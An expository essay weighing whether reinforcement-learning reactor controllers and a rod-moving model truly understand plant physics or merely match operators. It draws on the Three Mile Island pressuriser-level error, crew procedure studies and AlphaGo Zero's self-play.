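Testing for structural knowledge requires starting positions that leave the choice of bank open, such as Bank 1 at step 90 and Bank 2 at step 130, where both can move in either direction. In the sine-wave idealisation, Bank 1 is then about 1.7 times as steep as Bank 2, and its extra assemblies might raise this ratio to about 2.6. A model that had learned to use the more effective bank should choose Bank 1 for both modest increases and modest decreases. For a fair test, the training data should include many different starting positions but exclude this one and its neighbours. A model that has seen only two starting positions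 may fail on a third because two examples are too few to suggest a general rule.

The researchers could then reduce Bank 1's absorption to a fifth, which would make Bank 2 about twice as effective as Bank 1 without changing either bank's position. The model's input would have to include evidence of the change, such as the results of one or two trial movements, and the model must have trained on cores with various rod worths to be able to use it. Without such evidence, even an excellent reactor physicist would choose the wrong bank, so the same error by the model would not show a lack of domain knowledge.

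| Explanation | Random sampling, original start | Bank 2's numbers first | New start, Bank 1 steeper | Same start, Bank 1 weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural knowledge | Bank 2 alone stays near 76% | No change | Bank 1, moved the right distance | Switches to Bank 2, with a new distance |
| A stored rule to use the bank nearer mid-travel | Bank 2 alone stays near 76% | No change | Bank 1 | Stays with Bank 1 |
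| Forced choice and faithful imitation | Bank 2 alone common for increases, much less so for decreases | No change | No strong preference, since either bank will do | No systematic switch |
| Output format and greedy decoding | Bank 2 alone falls towards 30% | Bank 1 alone becomes common for decreases | Bank 2 under greedy decoding, because its numbers come last | Stays with Bank 2 |

The explanations can also be true together. Forced choice certainly applies to increases from the original start, and decoding could add to it for decreases, while the model might still have learned a good deal about how far to move each bank. The last column matters most for the claim of structural knowledge because it is the only one where choosing by a bank's position and choosing by its actual effect give different answers. To pass, the model would have to switch to Bank 2 and also move it the right distance,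 since a model that uses Bank 2 by default would choose the right bank by accident.

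## Reactor controllers trained by trial and error

The rod-moving language model learned from recorded commands, but researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train controllers, usually called agents, on simulated pressurised-water plants. Several of these agents learned to act in ways that their developers liken to operators' habits.

Most of this work is Korean, and much of it concerns startup, when operators do by hand many tasks that automatic systems do at full power. Kim, Yang and Lee (2020), in the slides for *Re-exploration of pretrained artificial intelligence model for a nuclear power plant*, describe operation between cold shutdown and hot standby as completely manual and say that startup or shutdown takes more than 20 hours.

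### One pressure and two valves

A pressuriser is a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and its water level misled operators at Three Mile Island in 1979. In normal operation it holds water with steam above it. Heaters boil some of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses steam to lower it. In a cold plant the tank is full of water, so pressure depends mainly on how much water is in the circuit. Because water barely compresses, a small surplus raises the pressure quickly.

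The charging valve lets water in and the letdown valve lets it out. Roughly,

rate of pressure change = K × (charging flow − letdown flow + expansion),

where expansion is the extra volume that the water gains each second as it warms, and K is large while the tank is full. Many pairs of valve positions make the bracket zero. An operator could hold charging steady and steer with letdown, or do the reverse.

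Kim and colleagues trained their agent on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a simplified three-loop Westinghouse plant developed by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The agent observes the coolant temperature, the pressure and its latest change, and the positions of the two valves. It can open or close each valve by 1.5% or leave it unchanged, which gives nine possible actions. The reward grows as the pressure approaches its target, about 25 kg/cm² or 24 atmospheres. If an episode (one run of the simulator) ends early, the agent receives a penalty equal to the number of steps remaining.

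By the last ten of 1,920 episodes, the agent was closing the charging valve as far as possible and controlling the pressure with letdown. Kim and colleagues write that this is similar to what operators generally do. They make the comparison only in that one sentence and don't support it with operator records, interviews or a score.

At the same conference, Bae, Kim and Lee (2020), in *An Autonomous Pressure Controller based on Approximation of Action Value Function*, reported a similar result with the same simulator and valves. They used deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward from each available action so that the agent can take the best one. Each valve has its own network, which takes the recent pressure as input and opens or closes the valve for a second at a time. A third network, the organiser, also takes the valve positions as input, and its output determines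 whether the commands to one valve, both or neither are carried out.

The reward is 2 points for every second in the target range, and −1,000 if the pressure leaves a wider allowed band, which also ends the episode. Episodes last at most 1,800 seconds, so a perfect score is 3,600. The organiser began to reach that score after about 12,000 practice episodes. It kept the charging valve about 10% open and mostly used letdown. Bae and colleagues say this "coincides with the way of human operator" and that the controller found its strategy without any prior knowledge.

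Neither study rewarded the use of a particular valve, which makes this preference more interesting than many others in the field. But the problem had few solutions. Two separately trained controllers that both correct the same error tend to overcorrect, so the organiser was likely to do better by blocking one of them. It only had to choose which one, and an agent choosing at random would match the operators half the time. The match can therefore at most double the odds of structural knowledge, which would raise a probability of 50% to 67%.

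Even that is probably too strong a conclusion. The letdown controller learned its task in about 710 episodes and the charging controller in about 9,000, so the organiser may have relied on letdown because that valve was easier to control. Bae and colleagues had widened the allowed pressure band for the letdown controller, which may explain some of the difference. Warming also adds volume that has to leave the circuit, and opening the letdown valve removes it directly. The two studies are not independent either, because any quirk of the simulator's valves would affect both.

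The operators' method may not be a heuristic, since a novice following the written procedure would do the same. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2022) analysed the plant's startup procedure in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers for Automatic Cold Shutdown Operation*. In their account, operators open the letdown valve during heating to keep the pressure from rising.

### How operators' rules enter training

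Lee, Koo and colleagues built this division of labour into their own controller. One learned policy controls pressure with the letdown and spray valves, another controls the pressuriser's water level with the charging valve, and if-then rules switch the heaters. The pressure policy's inputs are the pressure, the level, the positions of its two valves and the pressure's distance from the limits of its band. This policy cannot operate the charging valve, so it cannot choose between charging and letdown as the 2020 agents did.

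The pressure reward peaks at 27 kg/cm² and falls to zero at 25 and 29, the limits of the operators' band. The episode ends if the pressure reaches either limit. The level reward peaks at 50%, which is also the operators' target. An episode also ends after eight hours, the time the procedure allows. A trained policy that uses letdown, stays within the band and finishes on time is therefore doing what it was specified to do.

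The researchers compared these policies with conventional PID controllers, which respond to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The learned policies took about 84 hours to train and moved the valves less often, but PID controllers tuned by reinforcement learning had the smallest errors and generally reached the targets fastest. A PID controller has only three adjustable constants, so keeping to the operators' targets evidently requires little knowledge of the plant. The researchers did not compare the controllers with operators.

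Daeil Lee's doctoral thesis, *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), built operators' rules into training most completely. It covers raising reactor power from 2% to 100%. Lee drew up a timeline from the operating procedures and an interview with a senior reactor operator. In this timeline, operators first hold power at 2% while they withdraw the rods and add boron to compensate, then dilute the boron to raise power at a chosen rate.

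The timeline gives a desired power M for each moment, with an upper limit U and a lower limit L. If P is the actual power, T the average coolant temperature and T_ref its reference value in degrees Celsius, the reward is

R_power = 1 − (P − M) / (U − M) if P is at or above M,

R_power = 1 − (M − P) / (M − L) if P is below M,

R_temp = max(−1, 1 − |T − T_ref|),

R = (R_power + R_temp) / 2.

The temperature term applies once the plant generates electricity. The power band is 1% to 3% during the hold and 90% to 110% at the end. If power leaves the band, the episode ends and the agent loses the reward it could still have earned.

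Suppose power should rise by one percentage point an hour from the fifth hour. At the eighth hour M is about 5% and U about 6.3%, so a reactor at 6% gets a power reward of 0.21, compared with 1 for being exactly on schedule. Later in the climb, an agent that is on schedule but lets the coolant temperature drift 1.5°C from its reference gets (1 − 0.5) / 2, or 0.25. The procedure only recommends staying within 1°C, but the reward falls with any drift, even a fraction of a degree.

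The action set has an even stronger effect. The agent can increase power, decrease it or do nothing. "Increase" withdraws rods during the hold and adds unborated water afterwards, while "decrease" always adds boric acid, so the agent can never insert a rod. Even a policy that chose at random would climb from 2% by dilution alone, as operators do. This agreement is therefore certain under every rival explanation (P(A|R) = 1), so it is no evidence of knowledge.

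Sixteen if-then rules taken from the procedures control the turbine, the pumps and the connection to the grid. The agent mainly decides when to dilute, and even for that decision it receives its distance from the edges of the power band as an input.

Designers have good reasons to build expert knowledge into an agent before training, since one that could try every valve and pump in a plant would waste most of its training and might settle on something unsafe. Kim, Bae and Lee (2023), in *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*, chose each agent's observations and actions by analysing operating procedures, and argue that nuclear safety standards make expert knowledge necessary. For faults in a small reactor, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions*, first mapped the plant's functions and the equipment that serves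 each one. They then gave each function its own agent, with a reward for keeping quantities such as feedwater and steam flow in balance to within 3%. In both designs, people decided which equipment matters for which goal before the agents started training.

### A heat-up with fewer instructions

Bae, Kim and Lee (2023) make a similar criticism in *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*. They object that earlier agents, including one for raising power, learned to follow a predefined path, when reinforcement learning could find new strategies. They trained their own agent to heat the coolant after steam has formed in the pressuriser, and rewarded it only for results.

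Every simulated minute, the agent sets four valves and a heater. It observes the pressure, water level and temperature, along with each one's recent change, target and remaining error. It earns 10 points for each of the three that is within tolerance (1 kg/cm², 2 percentage points and 3°C), plus 0.1 for continuing. If the level or the combination of pressure and temperature leaves its safe range, the agent loses 10 points and the episode ends.

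Such a reward provides no signal of progress while the agent is far from a target, and heating takes hours. Bae and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching the state it ended in. The agent learned to control pressure and level after about 400 episodes, and temperature after about 4,200.

The trained agent brings the pressure to its target first, then the level, and finally the temperature. An operator might well work in the same order, although the researchers don't make this comparison. The order follows from the reward and the physics. Reaching the pressure target 50 minutes sooner adds another 500 points, while the temperature takes hours whatever the agent does, so the agent scores higher by settling the quick targets first when the targets conflict.

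Unlike a competent operator, the agent still broke safety limits late in training, ending 24 of 194 episodes this way. The penalty was no larger than the reward for one minute on one target, though the agent also lost the rest of the episode. Bae and colleagues suggest that violations were too rare in the training data, which contained 24 examples of them, compared with 71,400 examples that earned some positive reward.

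They also tested the agent on cooling, although its training had covered only heating. It successfully cooled the coolant from 160°C to 100°C while lowering the pressure and the level. In another cooldown test, they changed only the pressure target, and the level strayed before it recovered. The agent also had trouble adjusting pressure and level together at high temperatures.

The successful cooldown is better evidence of domain knowledge than a resemblance to operators, because a policy that only replayed a heating sequence would have failed. But the agent was tested on the same plant it trained on, where it had already learned to open the valve to the heat exchanger to stop the coolant from overshooting its target. A stored response of opening that valve when the coolant is too hot would also handle much of a cooldown. Changing the plant would be a stronger test than changing the goal,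 because the stored response might be wrong for the new plant.

### Newer controllers

*Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis* (Lee and Kim, 2026) repeats the claim of resemblance, this time about an agent for a small modular reactor. It divides the operators' work on an International Atomic Energy Agency training simulator into subtasks. If-then rules handle the subtasks with clear triggers, such as withdrawing rods and starting the turbine, and the agent handles boron dilution. The agent observes recent trends in power, boron concentration, reactivity and startup rate (how fast power is multiplying), converted into coloured images. It can lower the boron concentration by a fixed amount, such as 5, 2 or 1 parts per million, or hold it.

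The reward encourages progress towards 8% power and penalises actions that would push reactivity or the startup rate past their limits. The trained agent made smaller and less frequent dilutions as it neared 8%, then kept power within one percentage point of that level. Lee and Kim write that this resembles how experienced operators taper their boron adjustments to avoid overshooting. They attribute the agent's tapering to the trend images and to a reward that discourages late over-correction.

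Lee and Kim also trained an agent that received the current readings as plain numbers, and it overshot and oscillated. Both agents' rewards contained the same reactivity threshold, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and Kim credit the difference to the images. An agent that can detect how fast power is rising can slow the increase before power reaches the target, much as the rate-of-change term in a PID controller does. The rate of increase is useful information about how the plant responds, but it is a very small part of what an experienced operator knows.

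Lee and Kim also report a correlation of 0.9978 between the plant's power and an expected timeline. They wrote the timeline themselves, so the figure does not measure agreement with operators. Correlation can also be high between two curves that rise from 0% to 100% by quite different paths. For example, power that rises linearly with time has a correlation of 0.97 with power that rises with the square of time, although halfway through the first is at 50% and the second at 25%. In the actual run, power was 9.45% at a step where the timeline specified 15%. The learned agent controlled only the climb to 8%, and the if-then rules controlled the rest of the run.

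Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, describe what appears to be a subtler skill. Their agent uses the charging and letdown valves to bring the pressuriser's water level to 50% from about 70% or 30%. It observes the level, the error, the target and both valve positions. A second learning process produces an additional reward from a "potential", which assigns a value to each water level. The potential peaked at 54.9% in one descending run and at 45.8% in one ascending run, short of the 50% target in both cases. Seoung and Lee interpret this as lead compensation, which allows for the plant's delayed response, much as a driver brakes before reaching the stop line.

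The peak is not where the control policy aims, however. The basic reward still favours 50%, and the additional reward for moving from state s to state s′ is proportional to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential and γ discounts future rewards. Over a long run these terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

Everything except the starting value cancels, so no choice of actions can increase the total. A fixed potential can speed up learning, but it does not change which policy is best. In this study the potential changed during training and episodes were finite, so it could have influenced the final policy somewhat. But Seoung and Lee do not show that it led the policy away from the intended objective.

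Their other runs do not support the interpretation either. Lead compensation as they describe it would put the peak above 50% when the level is falling and below 50% when it is rising. The peak was on the expected side in four of the eight runs, the number expected by chance. They make no comparison with operators.

Bang and Kim (2026) found a better example of agreement but regarded it as a defect. In *Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent to plan rod movements for the APR1400, a large Korean reactor, as it drops to half power and returns each day. The agent observes the core's recent history and sets one rod speed for each of three stages of the power change. A core simulation then calculates the boron needed to reach the target power. The speed is constant within each stage, as operating procedures require,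 because the agent cannot vary it.

The reward depends only on how evenly power is split between the top and bottom halves of the core. It is highest when the halves are equal and falls to zero when one produces three times as much as the other. The agent kept the imbalance well within the safety limit for four simulated days. As training went on, it moved the rods less and relied more on boron, even though Bang and Kim wanted to use as little boron as possible.

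That habit matches the practice in the NRC manual, where operators keep the rods nearly withdrawn and use boron for slow changes. The match has a simple explanation, though another team might have called it rediscovery. Moving rods distorts the vertical power distribution, and the agent's reward carried no penalty for using boron. Operators follow their practice for much the same reason, but the agent only had to find that smaller rod movements earned more reward.

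### What the designers and the physics leave unexplained

| Behaviour | Put in by the designers | Forced or favoured by the physics | Still to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering pressure with letdown (2020 agents) | Target pressure, choice of two valves | Warming water has to leave the circuit | Why charging was the valve held nearly still |
| Raising power by dilution with the rods left alone (thesis) | The action set allows nothing else | Nothing further | Only the timing of dilution |
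| Pressure first, temperature last (2023 heat-up) | Equal reward for each target | Temperature changes slowly | Little |
| Smaller dilutions near 8% power (small reactor) | Penalties, small steps, trend images | Late dilution causes overshoot | How far the tapering adapts to a different plant |
| Few rod movements, more boron (load following) | Reward for axial balance, free boron | Rods distort the power distribution | Little |

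One could object that this sorting explains away too much. None of these agents trained on operators' recorded actions, so they cannot have copied the operators. The researchers did not reward the operator-like choice in the two 2020 studies or the load-following study, and in the load-following study they wanted the opposite. If people and a program reach the same practice separately, both are probably responding to something real about the plant. Lee, Kobayashi and colleagues make this argument for their rod-moving model too, writing that it and operators optimise over the same physical constraints.

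The objection is right about direct copying. When an agent finds a practice that nobody built in, that is evidence that the practice works well, at least in that simulator and for that reward. It is weaker evidence about what the agent knows, because trial and error can find the best valve for one plant without storing anything about why it is best.

### Comparing agents with recorded operators

None of these claims of resemblance is based on scoring the controllers against operators' recorded actions. The nearest recent example comes from experimental physics. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics Scattering Experiments* (2026) describes agents that adjust a microwave frequency to keep the nuclei in a target aligned. The researchers compared the agents with an operator's actions during a past experimental run and found that the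 agents controlled the frequency better in models built from data. This comparison measures performance, which differs from agreement because an agent can outperform the operator only by acting differently at some point.

A score of agreement between reactor operators and an agent would need a baseline for chance. Suppose each leaves the valves alone in 95% of ten-second intervals. Even if their actions were unrelated, they would agree at least 90% of the time, because both would usually do nothing. A fair score would give most weight to the intervals when either one acts.

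The operators would also need the same task as the controller. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025), a study of simulated digging, warns that its agent maximises a designed reward while people pursue implicit objectives. Its participants also used a keyboard and a flat view of the scene, which made smooth control harder. Reactor operators may likewise have implicit objectives, such as protecting equipment or preparing for the next step of a procedure, that most of these rewards leave out.

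Researchers can also examine a policy without comparing it with operators' practice. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor Cooling System* concerns a submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. The researchers approximated the learned policy with a simpler, transparent model and tested how well it coped with errors in the simulated plant. The robustness test is closer to the evidence needed to support a claim of structural knowledge.

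Reactor startup offers a natural test of whether an agent has learned to judge a valve's effect. Once steam forms in the pressuriser, it cushions the pressure, so the same valve movement has a much smaller effect. Kim, Bae and Lee note that charging and letdown are then no longer the dominant controls for pressure. Researchers could train an agent on pressurisers full of water with various valve sizes, let it observe a few responses after steam forms, and then ask for a change in pressure. If the agent had learned to judge a valve's effect, its first movement should be larger than it would be with a full pressuriser. Researchers should score that first movement, because even a simple feedback controller would eventually reach the target pressure by continuing to open the valve until the error disappeared.

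## Three Mile Island: an expert rule that failed

Treating agreement with operators as a sign of knowledge assumes that the operators' practice reflects how the plant works. That assumption failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when operators followed a rule from their training and a stuck valve led to a partial meltdown. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as the most serious in US commercial nuclear power history, although its small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health.

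*Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, attributes the accident to equipment failure and to operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition at certain times. The operators were licensed and experienced. The commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, found that their training had met government standards but had not prepared them for what they saw that morning.

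### The rule against a full pressuriser

At normal power, steam in the pressuriser cushions changes in pressure, and the rest of the cooling circuit is full of water. If the pressuriser also fills with water, operators say the system has "gone solid". Without the steam, even small changes in temperature or pumping can strain pipes or force safety valves open. The plant's operating procedure forbade filling the pressuriser except for pressure tests, and operators learned to prevent it.

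They also used the pressuriser as a gauge of how much water the whole circuit held, since no instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself. Write W for the volume of liquid water in the circuit, V for the volume of the circuit outside the pressuriser, and f for the fraction of V that steam occupies. Then

water in the pressuriser = W − V(1 − f).

In normal operation f is zero, so any water gained or lost shows up in full as a change in the pressuriser's level. A high level means there is too much water, and the right response is to supply less. This rule holds at any power, boron concentration or fuel age, so operators could follow it for a whole career without seeing it fail.

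### The first two and a half hours

According to the Kemeny Commission, the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped shortly after 4 a.m., while the reactor was at 97% power. The turbine shut down automatically. The coolant could no longer lose its heat, so it warmed and expanded, and its pressure rose from 2,155 to 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). A relief valve on top of the pressuriser then opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, although radioactive decay in the fuel continued to produce heat.

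The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, when the pressure was back down to 2,205 psi, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Backup pumps had started, but closed valves blocked both lines to the steam generators, and it took the crew eight minutes to find out.

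After two minutes the pressure had fallen to about 1,600 psi, and the emergency injection pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute while the water level in the pressuriser rose. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick switched off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he took the fast-rising level as a sign that the pumps were adding too much water and the system would soon be solid (completely full of water). The crew also began to drain water through the letdown line.

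At five and a half minutes, coolant outside the pressuriser began to boil. At about the same time, the pressuriser's level reading went off the top of its scale, which seemed to confirm that the circuit had plenty of water.

Other signs pointed to a leak. At 4:11 an alarm reported water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, and at 4:15 the tank that catches the relief valve's discharge burst its safety disc. The pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that an emergency procedure gave as a sign that the valve was open. A valve had been leaking for weeks, so the crew were used to a hot pipe and discounted the temperature, following another rule of thumb that had worked until then.

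Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was passing through them along with the water. Operators switched off two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. While the pumps ran, the mixture of steam and water carried heat away from the fuel. Once the pumps stopped, the steam and water separated, and the top of the core was soon uncovered.

The crew stopped the leak at 6:22 by closing a backup valve in the same line. Frederick told the commission that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this, and also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve was correct either way, but only the supervisor's suggestion might have reflected a diagnosis. The crew did not resume full injection for almost another hour, which suggests that they still did not know how much water was missing.

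About 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the circuit's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps on.

### Why the level rose while the circuit lost water

In the first minutes, the water level in the pressuriser rose because steam was leaking from the top. The leak lowered the pressure in the tank, so water from the rest of the circuit flowed up into it.

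The falling pressure then brought the coolant to its boiling point. Water boils at about 650°F at 2,200 psi, at 605°F at 1,600 psi and at 580°F at 1,330 psi. The hottest coolant was at roughly 580°F, so it had a margin of about 70 degrees at the start and none after five and a half minutes. At that temperature, each cubic foot of water that boils becomes about 14 cubic feet of steam. The steam pushes the surrounding water into the pressuriser, where there is room for it.

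In the formula, f is no longer zero. Suppose that the circuit has 10,000 cubic feet outside the pressuriser and 1,500 inside it, and that the pressuriser is half full, so W is 10,750. (These are invented round numbers, but of about the right size.) The circuit then loses 1,000 cubic feet of water, while steam comes to occupy 15% of the space outside the pressuriser. The pressuriser now holds

9,750 − 10,000 × 0.85 = 1,250 cubic feet,

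so it is 83% full. Someone who still assumed that f was zero would conclude that the circuit had gained 500 cubic feet.

Operators can tell the two situations apart by the pressure. Too much water raises it, whereas at Three Mile Island it was falling as the pressuriser level rose. The operators had no practice with that combination. The Kemeny Commission found that their training simulator, run by the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, could not produce it.

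### The warning from Davis-Besse

A similar accident had happened earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same designer. On 24 September 1977 the relief valve stuck open after a loss of feedwater, the pressure fell, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and operators shut off the emergency injection. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been at only 9% power with fairly new fuel, so there was little decay heat, and the core was not damaged.

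Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated, wrote to colleagues in November proposing clearer instructions on when operators could stop injection. One colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged fuel. Dunn wanted operators to keep injecting until the coolant was safely below its boiling point at the current pressure.

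The company's customer service department held the advice back because it worried that continued injection might make the system go solid. In August 1978 it asked another department to settle the question, but it got no adequate answer, and plants still had no new instructions in March 1979. The objection to correcting the old rule came from the rule itself, even among engineers who could have worked out when it failed.

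Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out on paper that the pressuriser's level could mislead operators during a small leak. The authority sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. Michelson had reasoned from how water and steam behave in the circuit. This is structural knowledge in the sense that matters for learned controllers, because it gave the right answer for a state outside operators' ordinary experience.

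### Procedures based on symptoms

Before the accident, operators generally had to diagnose an event to choose the right emergency procedure. The crew at Three Mile Island had a procedure for loss of coolant, but it was of little use because they believed they had too much coolant. US plants later adopted symptom-based procedures, which start from instrument readings and do not require operators to identify the fault first.

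*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes how crews use emergency procedures. When a reactor trips, the crew works step by step through procedures that specify which readings to check, how to interpret them and what to do. A shift technical advisor separately monitors the critical safety functions, which are conditions that must hold whatever has gone wrong. Westinghouse's guidelines list six, including core cooling, a working route for removing heat, and enough water in the circuit. If a function is in serious danger, the crew switches from its current procedure to the one for restoring that function.

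Under the Westinghouse guidelines, operators stop emergency injection only if several conditions are met at once. The Three Mile Island reactor had a different design, but its readings when Frederick cut the flow show what these conditions add.

| Condition for stopping injection | Three Mile Island, about four and a half minutes in |
|---|---|
| Coolant is below its boiling point by a set margin | Margin nearly gone; boiling began about a minute later |
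| Steam generators can remove heat | No feedwater was reaching them |
| Pressure is stable or rising | Falling |
| Pressuriser level is above a minimum | Met |

The old rule used only the reading in the last row. The new conditions also include the relation between pressure, temperature and boiling, which determines whether the pressuriser level can be used to judge how much water is in the circuit. They also rank the goals differently. A crew must keep injecting water even if the pressuriser fills, because an uncovered core is worse than a system completely full of water. Operators can follow the steps without working any of this out themselves.

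### Where crews still had to reason

Roth and colleagues tested for the NRC whether operators with such procedures need to understand the plant at all. They studied crews at two plants with pressurised-water reactors. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, mostly of four or five people, and the researchers analysed 38 runs on the plants' training simulators. They videotaped the crews and counted only what they did or said beyond the procedures as evidence of reasoning, because someone who merely followed the steps would have done the rest as well.

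One pair of scenarios resembled Three Mile Island. The steam generators lost their feedwater, and the procedure required the crew to open the pressuriser's relief valve and then close it. The valve kept leaking, although its indicator showed it as closed. The procedure covered the loss of feedwater but not the leak.

At first the crews could reasonably attribute the falling pressure and level to their own actions, since they were cooling the plant quickly to get feedwater back, and water contracts as it cools. Later the water level in the reactor vessel fell while the pressuriser's level rose, in some runs until the pressuriser was full, which cooling could not explain. Most crews identified the leak. To do so, they had to judge how large an effect the cooling should have had and notice that the readings exceeded it. They were better equipped than the 1979 crew because they could see the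 water level in the vessel.

In one version, the crews also had to decide whether to start emergency injection by hand. Injection would make up for the leak but might delay the recovery of feedwater. The only guidance was a caution that manual injection might be needed if conditions degraded. Most crews did not realise that this left the decision to them, and waited until conditions were bad enough to trigger a more explicit instruction.

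In the other version, crews restored feedwater by an unusual route and then returned to their earlier procedure, as instructed. Some of its steps would have undone this. Most crews saw the problem and skipped those steps, including ones that called for injection. Two crews declined to start injection because they attributed the readings to cooling when the relief valve was leaking. Crews in the same scenario could therefore skip a step because they understood the plant or because they misunderstood it.

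The remaining scenarios began with a leak from the high-pressure reactor circuit into a low-pressure system used for cooling after shutdown. A relief valve in that system discharged into a tank inside the containment building, and when the tank burst, the radiation made it look like an ordinary leak in the building. At one plant, the procedure told crews to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how. The other plant had a suitable procedure, but some crews could not reach it by following the steps because the symptoms appeared in the wrong order. Crews studied diagrams and alarm printouts to trace how water could get from one system to another.

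In each scenario, about a tenth of the crews failed to identify the problem. Roth and colleagues conclude that crews still need to assess the situation for themselves, but concede that their results also fit the view that procedures need only prevent core damage, not handle every fault well. Crews that followed every step by rote would still have prevented severe damage eventually, though the plant would have deteriorated further first. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the 38 runs show that such situations can arise but are little guide to how often they do.

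An earlier trial in the same project compared crews with the Cognitive Environment Simulation, a computer program that simulates some of the thinking involved in responding to a nuclear plant emergency. On the same kind of leak into a low-pressure system, the program and the crews used the same evidence and followed the same line of reasoning. The program detected disturbances sooner, partly because it did not have to work through procedures at the same time. The trial was more informative than a count of matching actions because it also compared reasoning, but it involved only one two-person crew of training instructors for each event.

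### A thought experiment: learning from operators before 1979

Suppose a control policy trained on perfect records of US operators before 1979 matched them in every situation, including ones missing from the records. Its agreement score would be 100%, but with a high pressuriser level and falling pressure, it would cut the injection and uncover the core. Operators cut the injection under those conditions at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

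Suppose a second policy acts as the operators do, except that it keeps injecting in this state. If it disagreed with them for the 142 minutes that the relief valve stayed open and agreed for the rest of a year, its agreement score would be 99.97%. That would round to 100%, even though the disagreement is what matters for the core. Training by trial and error on the Babcock & Wilcox simulator would not have exposed the rule's failure, because the simulator could not produce the state in which the rule fails.

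The second policy might have more domain knowledge than the operators, but departing from their practice doesn't prove it. Suppose a policy with structural knowledge would keep injecting 90% of the time, and a policy that imitates the operators would do so 5% of the time. Seeing the policy keep injecting then favours knowledge over imitation by 18 to 1. But a crude policy that never reduces injection would always keep injecting, so the same observation slightly favours the crude policy over the knowledgeable one.

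A second case would distinguish these policies. The pressuriser's level is just as high, but the pressure is rising, the coolant is far below boiling and the steam generators are working. The circuit now has a real surplus of coolant, so a policy based on how the circuit works should cut the injection. The imitator gets only this case right, and the crude policy only the leak. A policy that handles both must use something besides the level, although that might be a stored list of conditions like the one in the later procedures.

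### What a rule of thumb can store

A rule can contain knowledge that its users did not discover and cannot state. Although the operators' rule failed at Three Mile Island, it summarised real facts about steam, water and pipes. It had protected plants for years, even though the operators who followed it may never have calculated how much the pressure in a full circuit would rise.

People can also pick up such knowledge from experience. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than it should have been, and the lieutenant ordered everyone out moments before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant had not suspected that the main fire was in the basement, and attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein argued that years of fires had taught the lieutenant what to expect, and that the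 mismatch was enough to prompt a retreat.

A learned policy that cannot give reasons may therefore still have absorbed something true about a reactor, and if it matches a good heuristic, it may have absorbed the knowledge contained in that heuristic. It is harder to establish when that knowledge holds. The rule against letting the pressuriser fill worked as power and boron changed, but failed once steam formed elsewhere in the circuit. Engineers kept the rule after 1979, and Westinghouse's procedures still direct crews to stop injection once specified conditions are met, partly to keep the pressuriser from filling.

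## Go and chess programs that found human moves on their own

Programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves are much clearer examples of rediscovery than any of the reactor controllers, whose designers' choices could explain much of their agreement with operators. The programs trained on no human games, yet they found many moves and ideas that people had developed over centuries.

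### Learning from self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go in about three days. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first.

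Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out 1,600 continuations. The search uses p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge the positions they lead to, and it returns more often to moves that look promising. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. When the game ends, with z = 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training adjusts the network to reduce

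(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is small if v predicted the result, and the second is small if p was close to π. (A further term discourages large weights.) The improved network makes the next search better, and the better search gives the network better examples to learn from. After 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

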